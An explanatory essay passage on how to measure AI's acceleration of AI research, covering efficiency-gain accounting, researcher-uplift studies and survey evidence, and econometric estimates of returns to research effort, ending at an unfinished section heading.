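A hypothetical laboratory spends half its data budget on synthetic text and half on human-written text. The price of synthetic text halves, then halves again. If the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, the share of the budget spent on synthetic text shrinks each time. If it can easily replace human text with synthetic text, it buys so much more synthetic text that this share grows. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2 for the second case, meaning that a 1% fall in the relative price of synthetic text raises its relative use by about 2%.

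| | Saving from first halving | Synthetic text's new share | Saving from second halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 25% | 33% | 17% |
| Easy substitution | 33% | 67% | 40% |

Someone who kept using the original 50% weight would predict a 25% saving from the second halving, which is too high in one case and too low in the other.

Baqaee and Farhi found that such effects are large in real economies. Oil is hard to replace, so its share of spending rises when it becomes scarce. Allowing for these effects almost tripled the estimated damage that the oil shocks of the 1970s did to world output. Over the long run, industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. This shift reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. An AI company could see the same pattern if AI rapidly improves kernels but not, say, how fast the company can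 build data centres.

### When the bottleneck moves

In a training run, the effect of speeding up one step on the total time can change abruptly, because data preparation runs alongside the chips' calculations and the slower of the two determines the time per batch. Suppose the chips need 100 milliseconds per batch and data preparation needs 90. A kernel improvement that cuts the chips' time by 23%, to 77 milliseconds, saves only 10%, because the chips then wait for data. A 20% cut in preparation time, to 72 milliseconds, saves nothing by itself. Together the two changes save 23%, more than the sum of their separate savings.

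*Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured such a shift in the bottleneck on an image-recognition model. The processors could not decode PNG images fast enough, so the GPU often sat idle. Switching to JPEG, which decodes 5.8 times as fast, made training only 1.9 times as fast, because the GPU became the bottleneck. Storing the images already decoded and using a more efficient loading program added just 6% more.

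The same kind of improvement made almost no difference for text. Andersen and colleagues trained four language models of up to 3 billion parameters, and GPU calculations took 96–98% of the time even without parallel data loading. For one of these models, the slowest step in preparing the text could run about 290 times as fast as training. Changing the file format made less than a 1% difference. For one medical-imaging model, by contrast, decoding alone took 83% of the time when the steps ran one after another.

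Faster chips are therefore unlikely to leave a text model waiting for data soon, though models that also learn from images or video are closer to that point. *Preparation Meets Opportunity* (2025) reports that the speed gap between GPUs and ordinary processors is widening, and that data preparation is already a bottleneck for image, video, audio and recommendation models. This may not be true of every audio model, since the speech model that Andersen and colleagues tested kept its GPU busy.

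Bottlenecks also move inside a chip. Attention needs both matrix multiplications and exponentials. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs sped up matrix multiplications much more than exponentials. Exponentials then took up a substantial part of the work. The next version, Blackwell Ultra, doubled their speed and also made low-precision matrix multiplication faster. But in one test in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), an attention kernel ran about 2% slower on the newer chip, where other steps had become more limiting.

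### Dividing the credit when changes overlap

Two changes overlap if they remove some of the same waste. Suppose change A alone saves 4% of a run, change B alone saves 3%, and both together save 5%. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which studies AI agents that revise their own software, measures the interaction as the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains. Here the interaction is 5 − (4 + 3), or −2 percentage points, and in the data-loading example it is +13.

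The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, is a way to share out the 5%. It averages what each change adds over every order in which the team could have made them:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 1 |
| B, then A | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

A is credited with 3 points and B with 2, which add up to exactly 5.

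AI researchers more often use ablation, which means removing one change at a time from the finished system. Removing A cuts the saving from 5 points to 3, so A gets credit for 2 points. Removing B instead cuts it to 4, so B gets credit for 1. Neither gets credit for the other 2 points, because each change partly makes up for the loss of the other. The laboratory would still lose 1 point by dropping B, whatever B's Shapley value.

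Ablation can also give too much credit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern language model and reversed four recent improvements, one at a time. Multiplying the four effects suggested that together they had made training 3.55 times as efficient. When the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

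Logs that record gains in order give the correct total. Each record in the NanoGPT speedrun builds on earlier ones, so the individual speedups multiply to the overall speedup. The factors that METR (2026) gives for borrowed, adapted and invented ideas multiply to about 32, and the observed speedup over the same records was 31 (the difference is rounding). But the credit each idea gets depends on the order in which the ideas arrived. If A and B were speedrun records, A would get 4 points if it came first and 2 if it came second.

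The Shapley value removes this dependence but requires measuring every combination of changes. Five changes have 32 combinations, and *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 for an AI agent built from five components. The agent scored highest with tool use alone. Twenty changes, about the number in Karpathy's experiment, have more than a million combinations. A laboratory would have to estimate each change's share from a random sample of the orders in which the changes could be added, and with gains of 1% each, noise could easily hide the interactions. *Beneath the Surface* estimated interactions of 0.0 and +2.1 points for two pairs of changes, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

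### Why a running total shrinks

A company that adds up its reported gains will usually get too large a total, partly because some of the changes it kept did well in tests only by luck. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives an example from software repair. One component appeared to raise an AI agent's score from 29 to 36 solved tasks out of 52, the largest gain of any component, but the logs showed that it had made no edits. Several other components each added two to five solved tasks when used alone, but all the components together added only five.

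Statisticians call the effect of this selection the winner's curse. Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* examined features that Amazon launched after tests in 2023. Correcting for selection reduced their total estimated benefit by almost 60%, and one product group's share of the benefit fell by half. The correction moves each measured gain towards the typical result, and moves noisy measurements furthest. For example, if true gains are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and measurement error has the same spread, a measured gain of 1% is corrected to 0.5%.

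The Amazon tests measured customer behavior, which is much noisier than a kernel's running time. A laboratory that times its winning kernels again on fresh data should therefore lose less than 60%. Mudd and colleagues checked a similar correction against 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. The corrected estimates from the first run were about 21% closer to the second run's results than the uncorrected ones.

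Real gains can also expire when hardware or model designs change. The attention method FlashAttention made attention two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch code, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that it relies on memory sizes that differ between GPU generations. Researchers have since redesigned it for newer chips. Even small hardware differences can matter. In the tests in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, the older chip had 152 processing units available and the newer one had 148. A kernel that starts more than 148 blocks of work at once on the newer chip needs a second pass for the few left over, which leaves most of the chip idle during that pass. Recompiling the kernel for the new chip solves this. A change in model design can be harder to recover from, because even the best attention kernel is useless to a model that no longer uses that form of attention.

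Suppose an AI system finds eight gains a year, each of which lets the machines do 1% more work for 15 months before it expires. After five years, the company's list has 40 gains, which multiply to 49% more work. But only the last ten still apply, and they multiply to about 10%. The total stops growing after the first 15 months, because new gains only replace expired ones. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because an idea can stay useful after its code is replaced. Several redesigns of FlashAttention kept its central idea of working in tiles that fit in fast memory.

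New hardware also creates room for new gains. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) estimates that removing all remaining idle time from the matrix units would make one highly tuned kernel only about 3.7% faster. A different chip would have different bottlenecks, and engineers or AI systems could start optimizing again.

Double counting is a more ordinary problem. A kernel team may report that its work cut training time by 1%, and the team that runs the training cluster may report the same 1% saving for that quarter without saying that it came from the new kernel. A manager who adds the reports gets 2%. Two teams can also count part of a saving twice when they make different changes. If each team tests its change without the other's, they might report savings of 4% and 3% when the two changes together save only 5%.

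Finally, researchers may use up the compute that a gain frees. If a laboratory saves 5% of its chip time and fills it with more experiments, its spending stays the same, but the gain is still real because the laboratory gets more work for its money. The value of that extra work depends on the experiments, some of which researchers may have rightly considered not worth running when chip time was scarcer. Others may lead to further gains, which would be a form of feedback.

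### Checking the total with a ledger

A laboratory could keep a ledger of its gains and regularly compare their sum with the improvement in the whole training stack. Each entry would give the size of the gain, the baseline, the chip and model it applies to, the other changes in place at the time, and the team that reported it. To measure the total improvement, the laboratory would run a fixed job, such as training a medium-sized model to a set quality, on the same chips with its current software and with a saved copy from a year earlier. Because the job is fixed, growth in demand would not distort the result.

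Here is how a year with twelve reported gains of 1% might look, using invented numbers and simple addition:

| Entry | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sum of reported gains | 12 |
| Expired after a change of chip | −3 |
| Reported by two teams | −1 |
| Smaller when measured again | −2 |
| Overlap between changes | −1 |
| Expected total | 5 |
| Observed total on the reference job | 4.5 |

The unexplained half point could come from measurement error or from new features that slowed the software. If the observed total were higher than expected, the laboratory would look for unrecorded gains or for changes that work better together.

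Internet companies already do something similar. Facebook withheld six months of new features from 1–5% of users, then compared them with everyone else, according to Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout*. Goetz-Weiss and Cai's *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments* presents such holdouts and corrections for the winner's curse as the two established ways to estimate a total. A holdout measures the combined effect directly, so overlaps and expired gains can't inflate it, but someone has to keep the old version running. This is especially hard for a training stack, because last year's software may not run on this year's chips. The laboratory could instead compare each year's software with the previous year's on a chip that supports both, then multiply the yearly results.

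Gundlach and colleagues have come closest to checking whether individual gains add up to the total for AI research as a whole. They compared known improvements with the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small models, the improvements they tested, together with estimates for others from the literature, accounted for a factor of less than 100. For models as large as those of 2023, the improvements accounted for a factor of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

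Most of the factor of 3,360 comes from two large changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The other improvements in the calculation contributed a combined factor of 2.6. These figures are based on the number of operations, so they leave out kernels and schedulers, but they suggest that small gains in training methods did not add up to most of the progress.

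The total is very uncertain. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a 25% change in the estimated difference in how the two designs scale moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also found little evidence in historical data that scale-dependent improvements had mattered much.

The choice of baseline can change the apparent rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of ever-larger Transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with simpler Transformers of the same size. Estimates of how much cheaper or faster training a model like GPT-2 has become since 2019 vary for similar reasons. Willison (2026) quotes a 600-fold fall in cost, which includes the effect of cheaper hardware. METR cites one estimate of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware and another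 of a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost. A laboratory should therefore choose its reference job and baseline before adding up the year's gains.

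## How much more do AI researchers produce with AI help?

Much of the help that researchers get from AI never shows up as a saving in the training stack. For example, an agent might write the code for an experiment, find the bug that stopped a run, or draw a chart. Estimates of researcher uplift, which covers this help too, range from about 1.5x to 4x for 2026. They differ so much largely because they measure different things, including time per task, lines of code and researchers' own impressions.

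### METR's randomised trial

The best-known experiment, now mainly of historical interest, is METR's study of 16 experienced open-source developers, who were paid $150 an hour, between February and June 2025. The developers listed their planned tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

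The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their inexperience with such tools was part of the problem. Neither limitation applies to an AI laboratory in late 2026. But the developers were wrong even about whether AI was helping or hurting, which matters because many later estimates depend on people's impressions.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

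| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast, and a 4% cut about 1.04 times. Both later intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the new data suggest that AI gave at most a small speedup, but METR considers them unreliable because many developers avoided working without AI by staying out of the study or not submitting some tasks.

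Missing tasks can make an experiment understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on each. A ninth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer leaves the ninth task out of the experiment for fear of having to do it by hand, the measured saving is only 10%.

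Unfinished tasks can have the same effect, since the tasks developers gave up on when they had to work without AI were probably slow ones. Developers also had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have kept some developers away.

METR's data can't show how much larger the true speedup is. Developers' refusals to work without AI are weak evidence that it benefits them, though not necessarily that it makes them faster. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People may refuse to go back because the old way is tiring, even if the new way saves them little time.

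### Counting code

Companies can count what their programmers produce without taking AI away from anyone. At Anthropic, code merged per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic writes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality.

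Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to the "typical engineer", but Thomas Kwa of METR points out that the figure is a mean. A few people who each run many agents could account for much of the rise. The extra code has also made human review a bottleneck at Anthropic, so engineers probably spend some of the time they save on writing code checking it.

Output counts can also fail to show differences between successive models. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks developers using it went back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used this as a natural experiment. The developers merged work at almost the same rate as before, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable rise in merged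 work, while starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference.

By contrast, participants in METR's pilot on speeding up a fine-tuning script worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. The two results are compatible. The pilot compared Fable 5 with an older model than Opus 4.8, on a single task where every improvement shows up in a score. Merged work depends on reviewers and what the team has planned, and developers may have kept up their numbers during the shutdown by choosing easier tasks. Two and a half weeks is also a short time to see an effect on larger projects.

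### Asking the researchers

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than any of the experiments measured. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. An earlier survey, about Claude Opus 4.5, had fewer than 20 respondents. A post by the LessWrong user wunan quotes its results as a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x among heavy users.

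Anthropic expected the true figure in March to be "somewhat lower" than 4x. Outsiders have little evidence to check the figure against. METR later used non-public information to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

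The developers in METR's first trial thought AI made them about 1.25 times as fast, if we read their 20% estimate as time saved. They were actually about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's 4x to about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for people who have used AI every day for a year, or whether it grows as the tools improve.

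People may also report how much faster they work with AI, when what matters is how much more valuable their work is. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much more their work was worth with it. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three wordings METR used for the value question. The two can differ because a researcher might, for example, use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week when the project hardly needs one.

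Anthropic's poll tried to avoid this by asking about projects that people would have worked on even without AI. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on only because AI made them easy. That alone could explain much of the gap between 4x and METR's medians, though the respondents also did different jobs and used different models.

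Very high answers did not hold up well when METR looked into them. Seven respondents gave at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In another case, METR thought the respondent's agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but that this increased the quantity of output more than its value.

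METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking its staff were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This is consistent with a large benefit, but METR gives it little weight because the employer gains most from an employee's extra output.

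Poor surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the small sample, how the questions were framed and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

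Redwood Research would discount the 4x figure heavily. Its best guess for Mythos Preview is that the help was worth as much as making Anthropic's staff work 1.55 times as fast at everything, or 1.75 times as fast at research engineering alone. It describes this estimate as low in confidence and precision. It also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would answer closer to 1.5x than 4x. If the true figure were 4x, Redwood Research would cut its median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

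Transcripts of people's work with coding agents can also be used to estimate time saved. METR took 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff generated in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long the successful work would have taken without AI. METR then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent typing to the agent, counted in ten-minute blocks. The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor was also the only one who usually ran more than two agents at once.

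METR treats these factors as rough upper limits. Staff who estimated their own time savings for a few days gave lower numbers than the language model did. The transcripts also cover only work for which people chose to use AI, including some they would otherwise have skipped. For one person whose work METR checked in detail, this otherwise-skipped work made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI.

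Even an accurate speedup factor would apply to only part of the day. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so the day's work went 2.5 times as fast. But a researcher without AI would probably not have chosen to do 16 hours of coding for every four hours of meetings, so the gain in value is smaller than 2.5x.

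### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa's model tries to work out how much smaller. It starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. In its simplest form, the model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is M^β. With half of the time spent coding and eight times the code, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

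On the same assumptions, the researcher who codes at four times the normal speed gets an uplift of 2 rather than 2.5. Coding is no longer the scarce part of the job, so each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The true elasticity could be lower, in which case code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, as left shoes are of little use without right shoes. It could also be higher, if researchers can make up for less thinking by writing code to try more things. We might expect this to change the answer a lot, but it hardly does:

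| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed for 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Code output is the speed of coding multiplied by the time spent on it. With a low elasticity, researchers whose coding gets faster move most of their time to other work, so they can only have produced eight times the code if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The extra code adds little value, but coding takes so little time that they can do far more of everything else. With a high elasticity, researchers spend nearly all their time coding because code is so useful, and a speedup of less than 5 times is enough to produce eight times the code. The uplift is almost the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to less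 valuable work.

In the general model, with σ for the elasticity and g for the coding speedup, uplift U and code output M are

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

For σ = 2, β = 0.5 and g = 4.83, uplift is 0.5 × 4.83 + 0.5, or about 2.91, and code output is 4.83² ÷ 2.91, or about 8.

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. For small changes in the elasticity around 1, the effect on uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.39. Anthropic's multiple of 8 is close to that. If code output had risen 20-fold, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from about 3.4 to 6.0. The model's estimate will therefore become less certain if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

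Knowing how much code researchers produce helps more in estimating uplift than knowing how fast they write it. If Anthropic had reported only that each hour of coding was eight times as productive, the same elasticities would give uplifts from about 2.2 to 4.5. The amount of code reflects how researchers chose to spend their time, and therefore how useful they found more code.

The result depends much more on β. Kwa set it to one half because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. The simple formula gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

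AI probably also helps more with low-stakes code, such as plotting scripts, than with code where a mistake could ruin a large experiment. In a version of the model that allows for this, Kwa gets an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. But all these figures assume that AI helps only with code. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

### How uplift could be below 2

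If researchers spend half their time coding, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2 when code output rises fourfold. So if more than half of Anthropic's eightfold rise is padding, the true uplift would be below 2.

Kwa makes a rough correction for wordiness, one kind of padding, by assuming that AI makes code 1.83 times as long, a central estimate from METR's first trial. This reduces the eightfold rise in output to 4.4-fold, and the model with low-stakes and high-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the later AI models that raised it to 8 times don't seem much wordier.

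Researchers may also be producing code that does something new but barely useful. The model already assumes that extra code is worth less and less, but its value may fall faster than the model assumes. If researchers use their time sensibly, they only build tools they expect to be worth the time they take. A tool built 25 times as fast with AI should therefore be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as other code that would take equally long to write by hand.

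But researchers may not use their time sensibly. The model estimates the value of code from the hours they spend on it, so it overestimates the uplift if they write more code because working with agents is fun or because managers encourage it. This problem may get worse as the tools improve, whereas wordiness is more likely to stay roughly constant.

Kwa still thinks uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Some colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Redwood Research's guess. Rush is also more worried about whom Anthropic counts as a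 contributor, since the average covers everyone who merged any code in the past year, whether or not they do research.

An uplift of 2 or 2.5 would not double the pace of AI progress, because research also needs compute.

### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement with records it may already have. Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. One is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, reading papers, instructing an AI agent and checking its output, and the company would report the average share of time spent on each.

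In Kwa's model, the share of time that researchers now spend coding would reveal the elasticity. The share before AI matters more. Software that starts tracking time now can't measure that earlier share, but old calendars and code histories might give a better estimate than asking people. Time records would also show how much of the time saved on writing code goes into reviewing it. They would miss time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on a walk, and they can't show whether an hour of checking is more tiring than an hour of writing. Some staff will also not want software monitoring their screens.

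Another proposed metric is the capital share, which is the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to compute. If AI agents take over work from people, a company should spend relatively more on compute and less on salaries. But the share also rises when a company buys more chips for larger training runs. The metric would be more informative alongside a breakdown of how the company uses its compute, because running research agents would increase the company's internal use of its own models.

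The number of researchers is easier to measure but harder to interpret. A laboratory might need fewer people if AI does more of the work, or it might hire more because each person achieves more with AI and some tasks still need people.

Staff surveys remain the cheapest source of data. Chan and colleagues suggest asking about separate kinds of work, such as debugging, designing experiments and reviewing AI output, instead of asking for one overall number. METR would ask about value instead of speed, and would ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than employees about the employees' output. To find out how much of the extra code is padding, a laboratory could also randomly sample merged changes and have engineers judge, a few months later, whether anyone had used them.

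## What do econometric studies say about turning research effort into AI progress?

A laboratory that permanently doubles its research effort speeds up at first, but the extra speed fades as its researchers use up the easier ideas. Economists describe this with an idea production function, which links research effort to growth in efficiency. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use this form:

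growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is efficiency, for example how little compute it takes to train a model of a given quality. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research effort adds up at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort achieves.

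The returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β. This is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose a laboratory has done 100 researcher-years of work. If r is 1, doubling its efficiency takes another 100 researcher-years, and the next doubling takes 200. If r is 0.5, the first doubling takes 300 and the second takes 1,200. Forecasters care whether r is above 1 because, in simple models, that determines whether fully automated research could keep accelerating by itself.

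The method of estimating r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020). In its simplest form, it divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. The paper's own estimate was 0.32, so the US needed almost nine times the research effort to double its productivity.

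### Estimates for software

Software seems to have higher returns to research effort than the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues' best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers test proposed changes on a public platform. Erdil and colleagues measure research input by the number of tests per day, and efficiency by the fall in computing needed to play at a given strength. For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and used the number of people publishing on the subject as research input.

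| Field | Data on efficiency | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | About 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (which check whether logical conditions can all hold) | Doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

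Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the evidence behind it is weak because the two-year doubling time for solvers combines Moore's law with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value for software, taken from Erdil and colleagues' work.

Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort can be very misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which would put r at 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. The shortcut works only when efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time.

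### Measuring efficiency through effective compute

None of these figures is for language models. Researchers have to infer a language model's efficiency from the compute needed to reach a given capability. If one model needs 9 units of training compute to reach a benchmark score and a model from a year later needs 3, efficiency has tripled. The later model used 3 units of physical compute but 9 units of effective compute, measured at the earlier model's efficiency.

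*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares measuring AI efficiency to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth that other inputs can't explain. Efficiency in this sense includes anything that makes a model better without more compute, such as better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that data may account for most of the progress. In one early case, developers trained a small model to imitate the larger language model BERT. The small model kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train.

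These estimates measure training compute in arithmetic operations, so they don't count faster kernels or better schedulers. Such gains appear in the idea production function as extra research input, because they give the laboratory more compute for experiments. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds that they look minor compared with improvements that reduce the number of operations.

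Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave the early standard figure, a factor of about 2.8 a year, often rounded to 3. Gundlach's newer figure is about 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 when post-training (the further training that turns a base model into a finished product) is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 for catching up with capabilities that another model has already reached.

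Some of these estimates differ because they measure different things. Matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its level, partly because a developer can train on the existing model's outputs. But even estimates of the same quantity are uncertain. Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, and nobody outside them has good data on post-training. Some methods also assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

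Epoch AI's comparison of two models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

The value of r depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. Cunningham and colleagues calculate r for leading laboratories by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research input, weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. Staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research input triples every year. If efficiency also triples every year, r is 1. The table gives r for other estimates of efficiency growth, including one from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on the origins of algorithmic progress.

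| Source | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 0.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8x | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI | 10x (2x to 50x) | 2.1 (0.6 to 3.6) |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 2.5 to 3.7 |

These values of r are crude. The second and third rates cover 2012 to 2023, while the growth in research input comes mostly from later years. The calculation also uses the same shortcut that failed for Stockfish. Research input may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share is, but if it is substantial, r is lower than the table's values.

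### Progress that depends on scale

All these calculations assume that efficiency grows because of a steady supply of better methods. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the growth they could explain to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the switch to early Transformers alone increased efficiency by a factor of 352.

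The Transformer was a single invention, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because compute budgets grew about fourfold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an observer who compares each year's models with the LSTM will see what looks like a steady flow of new ideas.

If this is right, historical estimates of r give researchers credit for gains that depended on larger budgets, and research would achieve less if budgets stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

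capability = training compute × (efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller)

With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency again to 200 adds no capability until the laboratory buys more compute.

The real limit may not be so strict. Laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were planning to scale up, and might have found other methods if compute had been fixed. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which it considers easier to explain by better data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their LSTM results to models that use roughly 100,000 times more training compute than the ones they tested.

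Common measures of progress can't settle the question because they build in an assumption about scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes in its main estimates that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. It notes that progress with a fixed amount of compute could look quite different if that assumption is wrong.

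### Can researchers replace compute?

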